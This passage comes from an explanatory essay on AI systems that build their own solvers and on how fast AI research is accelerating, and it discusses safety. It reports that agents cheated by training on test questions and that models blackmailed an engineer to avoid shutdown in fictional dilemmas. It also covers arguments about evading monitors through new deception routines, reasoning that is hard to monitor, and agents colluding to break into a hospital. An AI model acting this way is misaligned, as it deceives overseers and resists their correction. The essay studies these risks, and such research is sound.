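3. A computer replays the recorded moves through these functions. When a function gives a wrong answer, Gemini receives the error message and tries again. This game took 2.4 requests to Gemini on average, and the finished code made no mistakes on 10,000 new test moves.
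4. Gemini writes several functions that estimate which player is ahead. Versions of the system that use them play one another, and the best function stays.

To choose a move, the system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that here explores 1,000 continuations and concentrates on the moves that have gone well so far. Suppose each player has made five marks and it is X's turn. O holds the first three squares of the fourth row and would win by marking the next one. X has no such threat. The function for legal moves returns the 26 empty squares, and the search first tries each of them. If X marks a corner, O can complete the row, and the function that checks the result reports a loss for X. The search keeps returning to that reply, so the average result for the corner falls, as it does for every other move that leaves the row open. More and more of the continuations therefore begin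 with X blocking the row, and the system plays that move. Gemini has no part in this decision because its work ended before the game began.

Lehrach and colleagues tested this system against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves from the same rules and records. In 200 games of four in a row, the system won 182, lost 17 and drew one, and neither side lost a game by making an illegal move. This is good evidence that a model can build a solver that outperforms it.

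The results in other games are harder to interpret. The system won all 200 games of backgammon, but only because Gemini forfeited every one by making an illegal move or failing to produce a valid one in time. Forfeits also account for 189 of its 200 wins at an invented version of chess, so the wins in these two games are little evidence of how well the solver plans. In gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring procedure, the code still got about a quarter of the test moves wrong after 500 requests. In one of the invented card games, the system lost more often than it won.

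Nearly perfect code doesn't guarantee good play either. The backgammon code was right on more than 99.9% of test moves, yet the system lost 185 of 200 games to the same search method using the real rules. Lehrach and colleagues don't explain this result, but *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) suggests a reason. It reproduces the advantage over direct play in noughts and crosses and Connect Four, then argues that accuracy on random games is a poor guide to a solver's strength. An error in a rule that matters in one position in a thousand hardly lowers the accuracy score, but a good opponent may steer the game towards that position.

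The finished player combines a general search method with rules and a scoring function that Gemini writes for each game. The General Problem Solver had the same division in 1959, except that people had to write the specialised part. Lehrach and colleagues also trained a small neural network to choose moves immediately, without search, giving it ten million training steps inside the game that Gemini had written. In Connect Four it lost all 200 games to the version that searched. Longer training might have helped, but at this scale the general search method was worth keeping.

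### Coordinators that create their own helpers

Some systems build helpers, called sub-agents, instead of programs. A coordinator receives a large task, such as finding the opening hours of 200 museums, and creates sub-agents to work on different parts of it at the same time. It can give each sub-agent its own role, underlying model, tools and background information, and nobody has to fix the list of sub-agents in advance (*SwarmBench*, 2026).

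The Chinese company Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train the coordinator of its Kimi K2.5 model to create sub-agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains that creating a sub-agent is one of the coordinator's possible actions, so training can reward it for creating sub-agents when they help. K2.5 can run up to 100 sub-agents, with 1,500 coordinated steps, and its successor K2.6 can run 300 sub-agents. This training changes the coordinator's parameters but not the sub-agents'.

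This shows that a coordinator can learn when to divide up work. It is weaker evidence that a system can build specialists, because a sub-agent is often a copy of the same model with new instructions. A copy can concentrate on two museums without the notes on the other 198, and many copies finish sooner than one. But these advantages come from organising the work and don't give the system a new ability.

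Dividing the work can also make the result worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations and six benchmarks. The researchers gave every arrangement the same tools and computing power, so a team couldn't do better simply by doing more work. The teams' results ranged from about 80% better than a single agent's on financial analysis to 70% worse on a planning task. Financial analysis divides easily, because one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. Planning is harder to divide because each step depends on the ones before it, so agents have to pass on everything that matters. If each handover goes right 95% of the time, a series of ten goes right only about 60% of the time.

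Larger teams also take more work to coordinate. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that each agent processes the least text in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. This measures the agents' workload, not the quality of the websites they build.

An experiment in *SwarmResearch* (2026) tested how much ability the coordinator needs. In a stripped-down version of the system, the coordinator can choose which earlier solution a sub-agent should try to improve, but can't suggest how. The researchers used MiniMax M2.5, a cheaper model, for the sub-agents, but it struggled as coordinator even in this limited role, so they gave that job to Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model may therefore be good enough to improve a solution but not to judge which solution deserves more work. The experiment compared only two models, but the result fits the suspicion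 that a collection of specialists still needs a fairly general coordinator. The full system, with a budget of $50 per task, beat an earlier team of agents on 10 of 15 optimisation problems and matched it on two.

### Agents that train other models

A trained model is a more substantial specialist than a copy with new instructions, because its new ability is in its parameters. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested whether agents can produce such a model. In each job, an agent received one of four small base models, which can continue a text but are bad at following instructions, and had to improve the model's performance on one of seven benchmarks. The agent had internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. It had to find its own training data, choose a method, write the code and submit a trained model. Each agent faced all 28 combinations of model and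 benchmark.

In one of these jobs, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model with four billion parameters to write short Python programs. The base model had solved none of 20 sample problems. Claude collected about 203,000 training examples and started training, but the run hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing-file error that stopped the trained model from loading. This model scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, Claude trained again on 30,000 examples, and the final score was 37.3%. Claude's own part of the work cost $4.62.

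The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. The developers' own versions of the same models, trained to follow instructions, averaged 51.1%. But the untrained models reached 18.1% when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt. About two thirds of the best agent's improvement was therefore available without training, and much of it probably came from learning to answer in the right format.

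More recent agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and for a new system that uses the language model GLM-5.2. The figures in the table are percentages averaged over the four base models.

| Benchmark | Untrained | GPT-5.6 Sol's models | TrainExplorer's models | Developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
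| School mathematics | 20.4 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Writing Python | 12.8 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

In eight months, the best agents went from closing about a third of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' models to closing over 70% of it. They already beat the developers at calling functions, where the model has to turn a request into an exact command for another program. The agents had the advantage of training a separate model for each benchmark, while the developers' models had to handle all seven. But the agents had only ten hours on one chip, far less than the developers had. Competition mathematics is among the agents'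 weakest results even though its answers are easy to check, so easy checking isn't enough by itself.

Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions. Rank and colleagues used another language model to detect cheating, and replaced the score of each run it flagged with the untrained model's score. They acknowledge that it may have missed some cases, so a few of the March results could be too high.

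*TrainExplorer* also addresses a weakness in the builders. Most agents choose a familiar training method at the start and then only adjust its details. The researchers gave *TrainExplorer* a library of more than 300 papers on training methods and allowed each experiment to change only one component. It switched strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for an ordinary agent running the same language model, and its average score was 7.3 points higher. So the language model could use a wider range of methods, but people had to set up the system to make it consider them.

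On most of the benchmarks, these agents have not built solvers better than themselves. Leading models can solve nearly all of these competition problems directly, while the best specialist the agents trained averages 11%. A small model is still useful if a company needs cheap answers to millions of simple requests. But a better test of whether a system can extend its own abilities would be whether it can build a solver for a task language models do badly, such as forecasting the weather from raw measurements.

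### Systems that improve the builder

A system that builds solvers might also get better at building them. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible for real software, so newer systems make a change and test whether it helps.

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Hu, Lu and Clune had one agent write new agents as code, test them on sample problems and keep an archive of them to draw on for its next design. The best of these agents outscored human-designed agents by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 on a mathematics test. The designing agent stays the same throughout.

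*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that picks an agent from its archive and has it edit its own code, perhaps to give itself a better tool for searching files. The system then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it works. Editing an agent is a programming job, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. The system's score on SWE-bench, a set of faults from real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%.

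This large gain came from changes to the code around the agent's language model, such as the agent's tools and the way it checks its work. The model itself never changed, and neither did the procedure that maintains the archive and picks the next agent to edit.

Later systems loosen some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do, because a mediocre agent may have a design that leads to excellent ones. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem, without needing a separate period of self-improvement. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and have improved in more than one field.

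*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead changes the language model itself. It generates many practice tasks in which an agent has to train another model, then uses the records of those attempts to teach a model how to train others.

Gains in more than one field could help show whether there is one general builder or several. The work so far can't yet show this, because most of it concerns programming and related tasks, and a better programmer would do better at all of them either way.

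### How much of the work people still do

In Drexler's model, a system becomes general as machines take over the work of AI developers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how far this has gone at one company. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over, rather than from better models.

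The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved starting one. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a 29% success rate, from the same study, for creating environments to train and test models. This low rate matters more than most of the others because nearly every system that builds its own solvers relies on an automatic test that somebody else has written. A system that could reliably write such tests would need much less help.

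People also still decide most of what is worth building. OpenAI's staff credited the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mainly to people, although some who worked on the early stage of training said they had developed ideas together with the company's programming agent, Codex. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that agents were contributing to every stage of research but still did little high-level planning. One OpenAI researcher felt they were better than the models at picking promising ideas but was not at all sure this would last.

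### What would count as a full demonstration

To fully demonstrate that it can build its own specialists, an AI system would have to detect a task it can't do well, build a solver that does that task better than the system can alone, and repeat this across unrelated fields. Existing systems meet different parts of this standard.

| System | Who notices the gap | Where the test comes from | Is the solver better than its builder? | Range so far |
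|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | People | People write it | Often | Problems with a score a computer can calculate |
| Code World Models | People | Rules and recorded games | Clearly, in some games | Two-player games |
| Kimi K2.5 | The coordinator, within a task people set | Rewards during training | Helpers are mostly copies | Tasks that divide into parts |
| PostTrainBench agents | People | People supply it | Rarely | Seven language benchmarks |
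| Darwin Gödel Machine | People choose the skill | An existing benchmark | Yes, later versions beat earlier ones | Programming |

Researchers could test all the requirements together by giving a system a hundred ordinary requests, such as forecasting a river's level, identifying crop diseases from photographs, drawing up a hospital rota and playing a card game the researchers have just invented. The requests wouldn't mention building anything. The system would already be able to do half of the tasks well, and it would have to recognise that building solvers for those would waste time. The researchers would then compare its results on hidden problems with those of an identical system that has the same amount of computing power but isn't allowed to write or train anything.

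The results would be easier to interpret if the researchers included some tasks for which no ready-made solver exists, because a system that downloads a finished river model from the internet has not built a solver. They should also include tasks that come without a test. For the river, the system could make its own test from last year's measurements, as in the bakery example. Making a test for letters of condolence would be much harder, because the system would first have to find out what makes such a letter good, perhaps by asking people.

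The system's failures would also help show what it lacks. If it succeeded with the river and the card game but kept failing with the letter, it could probably build solvers only for problems with checkable answers. If it succeeded only after people supplied a good test, its weakness would be in judging solutions, not building them.

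## What the answer implies for the pace and safety of AI development

A better general algorithm would improve every skill at once, while specialised solvers would have to be improved one by one. In *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, DragonGod therefore concluded that AI would progress much faster under the compact hypothesis than under the ensemble hypothesis, and called this perhaps the post's main finding.

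DragonGod supported the conclusion with an economic argument. An insurer profits from estimating risks accurately, but each further gain in accuracy is worth less than the one before. If the first gain is worth €1 million and each later one is worth half as much as the last, the total will never exceed €2 million. If the AI improvements behind those gains also helped with medicine and shipping, a developer could keep earning from them. If they helped only with insurance, further improvements would soon cost more than they were worth, and AI far beyond human ability might never appear.

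DragonGod accepts that there are exceptions, such as markets where the most accurate competitor wins nearly all the business, so a small improvement can be very valuable. A commenter added that the profit from a bet depends on how much better you are than the people you bet against, so returns should rise steeply as an AI approaches human ability and flatten only afterwards.

Another commenter asked why an AI that can run in parallel couldn't learn every field. If one field takes a month, a thousand copies could learn a thousand fields in the same month, and those skills together might be worth nearly €2 billion. Development in the ensemble world would then cost more but not be much slower. The extra cost would also fall as the builder of solvers improved. gjm pointed out that a better builder helps everywhere, so halving the cost of learning one field would halve the cost of learning a thousand.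 Running more copies can't speed up learning that depends on slow physical processes, such as wheat ripening, but a single general algorithm would face the same delay.

DragonGod's conclusion therefore holds best for a fixed collection of solvers, where people have to add each one by hand, and is much weaker for a system that builds its own. The pace of AI also depends more on AI research than on any other field, and a system could speed up that research a great deal while still being very bad at law.

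### Deep insights and accumulated tools

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar argument in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought intelligence rests on a few deep insights, and that an AI that could improve its own design might go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours. One project could then get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought an intelligent system depends mostly on a huge stock of knowledge and tools that many people build up and trade, so a single project couldn't outgrow the whole economy because it would keep needing other people's tools.

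Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools and uses each one to make better tools. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had followed roughly this plan since the 1960s, and it led to useful inventions but not to explosive growth. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools made it easier to edit and share documents but didn't improve the brains doing the research, whereas an AI that rewrote itself would improve the researcher itself.

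The two debated again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. According to a sponsor's note in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), the firm planned a new panel on the question for October 2026.

Events since then give some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Language models learn by a fairly simple method, which seems to favour Yudkowsky, but they learn from an enormous stock of human writing, the kind of accumulated content Hanson had in mind. Several companies have also stayed close together in capability. Neither position depends strictly on the number of algorithms in a mind. Yudkowsky's 2002 design had many specialised parts, and he still expected it to improve itself.

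### How much AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies now resemble UberTool, since they use their models to build better models. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates, because Anthropic removed key details before publication. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the details could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development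 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

McCandlish also said in December that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms and not just more computing power, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. This suggests that ideas matter a lot, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from a few deep ideas or hundreds of small ones, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

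Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its software in twelve months, and each doubling also doubles the speed of its AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the last, the second will take 8.4 months and the third about 5.9. If this continued forever, all the doublings together would take 40 months, though physical limits would end the series sooner. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much work as the last, the second will take 15 months and progress will slow down.

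People disagree about which case is more realistic. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. Both findings could hold for a while if AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder.

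Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed the same feedback loop with Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They considered a case in which the number of chips stays fixed and AI keeps finding better ways to use them, so that perhaps ten years of progress happens in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He expects automated research to quickly fix current weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data models need, and to produce AI that learns flexibly from experience.

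Some algorithms help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design multiplies training efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that credits the whole gain to software will overestimate what it could achieve without more chips. Davidson thinks the error is small in practice, because companies probably remeasure their progress every few months.

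A collection of specialists in writing code, running experiments and designing chips could drive the same loop without a single general algorithm, if together they covered enough of the work. If they made 90% of the work ten times faster and left the rest to people, research would go about five times faster. If they covered only half the work, research would go less than twice as fast, however good they were. The three designs would differ more in how they affect other fields. One general algorithm that got better at research might also get better at medicine and law, while a set of research specialists would have to build solvers for those fields afterwards.

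### What a speed limit would have to measure

The architecture matters more directly to anyone who wants to slow AI down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from one fairly simple process, learning to predict a very large body of data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes the field's many techniques as mostly ways of harnessing what a model gains from this process. He proposes that companies track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the reinforcement-learning stage. They would agree on limits based partly on this loss, and not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

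Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but points out that this measure leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models. In these figures, a lower loss means better prediction, and the capability score is Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

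| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki could still be right that pretraining supplies the underlying intelligence and later training mostly brings it out. But a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more later training. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

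A system that builds its own solvers would be even harder to limit in this way, because it could write a program or train a small model after release and gain an ability that no measurement of the original network would show.

### When the system can build around a safeguard

Ruthenis believes general intelligence has a sharp threshold and infers that safeguards tested below it may fail above it. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes a system below the threshold as a large stock of ready-made routines. Developers could find the routine for deceiving people and monitor or remove it. Above the threshold, the system can create new routines, including one that deceives people indirectly. If developers removed everything such a system knew about lying and then asked it to sell used cars, it might work out that buyers pay more when nobody mentions a car's past accidents.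 A monitor looking for the old routine wouldn't detect this.

Ruthenis expects trained values to fail similarly. A routine that rejects plans harmful to people responds only to the kinds of harm it has learned to detect, so it may not respond once the system starts thinking in new terms. The system might even remove the routine, as a person can overcome a phobia through exposure therapy.

Developers could try testing safeguards on a weak AGI first. Ruthenis argues that the general component would control very little in such a system, so the safeguards that looked most effective would be ones that did not address it. Detecting the component as it forms and stopping training then might help, but in 2023 nobody had the tools to do this.

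Much of this argument would hold without the threshold, because any system that builds its own solvers can build one its monitors don't recognise, even if that ability developed gradually. Only a system with a fixed collection of solvers avoids this problem. The threshold matters because it would leave developers no chance to learn from mistakes. If the ability to build solvers grows gradually, they may see a monitor miss something minor and fix the monitor before the next model. One commenter suspected that AI passed any such threshold long ago, in which case developers can already learn by trial and error.

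Some safeguards seem to be weakening gradually. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read the reasoning will miss more as this continues, so Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on tools that inspect activity inside the network. This problem could arise with any design that can reason without writing its reasoning out.

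### Separate services and unplanned networks

Drexler concluded, more hopefully, that nobody has to build a single agent that pursues its own goals for years if a set of services can do everything people want from an AGI, including developing new services. A translation service, for example, only has to finish the translation. Drexler also argued that people could have AI systems check one another and make collusion difficult by giving them different training, different information and no memory of past dealings.

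The pace and safety of AI development depend more on how people organise AI than on how intelligence works. A company can run one general model as many short jobs, each with access only to what it needs, or it could connect many specialised systems to a coordinator that pursues a single goal for years. Ruthenis would object that creative work can't be separated from the pursuit of goals. But mathematicians have obtained major proofs from AI by giving it particular problems, which suggests that much creative work can be done in bounded tasks. It doesn't show that these systems are safe in other settings.

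The architecture affects how well checkers catch errors. If two checkers each miss one error in ten, independently of each other, both will miss only about one error in a hundred. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, both may miss as many as one in ten. Specialists that learned from different data would probably catch more errors together than copies would, though they can still share a blind spot if their data had the same gap.

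Tomašev and colleagues see a danger in the arrangement that Drexler finds reassuring, because general ability could arise across a network in which no single agent looks dangerous. One agent might collect the names of a hospital's staff, another write friendly emails, and a third test whether passwords work. Each could pass a safety test for its own job, yet together they could break into the hospital's computers. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to deal with one another in controlled markets that keep records, track reputations and allow people to intervene.

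Companies have begun to test part of this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists an evaluation of whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. But a hundred agents can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so nobody can test every combination in advance, and the network has to be monitored while it runs.

The warning applies to all three designs, because copies of one general model can divide up a harmful task just as specialists can. But testing agents individually could miss the general ability of a group of specialists, while it would at least reveal the range of a single general model.

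### Whether good conduct spreads as far as skill

If one algorithm produced all of a system's behaviour, correcting that behaviour in one setting might correct it everywhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested something close to this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, models from several companies had sometimes done things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, and its good behaviour in chat didn't carry over reliably to situations where it could use tools. In those situations, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned from text about how an AI behaves, much of it probably science fiction.

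The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
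| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last result is the most interesting because the training was so unlike the test. In the training, the user had the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. This training used one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of examples and led to better results on a separate automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehaviour rose back to 19%.

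Training on cases that resembled the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved.

So good conduct can spread widely, at least when training teaches the reasons for it. But Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues were describing the methods that worked best. Together they fit a system with some widely shared dispositions and many habits confined to particular contexts, which could exist under any of the three designs.

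When a system moves into a new field, it may learn to do the work more easily than it learns to behave well. A program that doesn't run fails in any field, and the system can use the failure to find what to fix. Concealing a mistake from a customer may cause no failure, so the system learns nothing from it unless somebody is checking. This would be true of a single general algorithm as well as of a collection of specialised problem solvers.

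It is hard to tell how far the good conduct extends. Kaplan's figures show larger Claude models misbehaving less on an automated test, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But he warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. This doesn't always make them look better. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger judged most language models of the time to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones.

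Systems that build their own solvers have a difficulty that the other designs don't, because a solver doesn't automatically inherit its builder's training. When Claude trains a small model to write Python, the small model starts from its own parameters and learns from the examples Claude collects, not from Claude's training on ethical dilemmas. If the examples reward code that passes a test by cheating, the small model may learn to cheat, even if Claude would refuse to.
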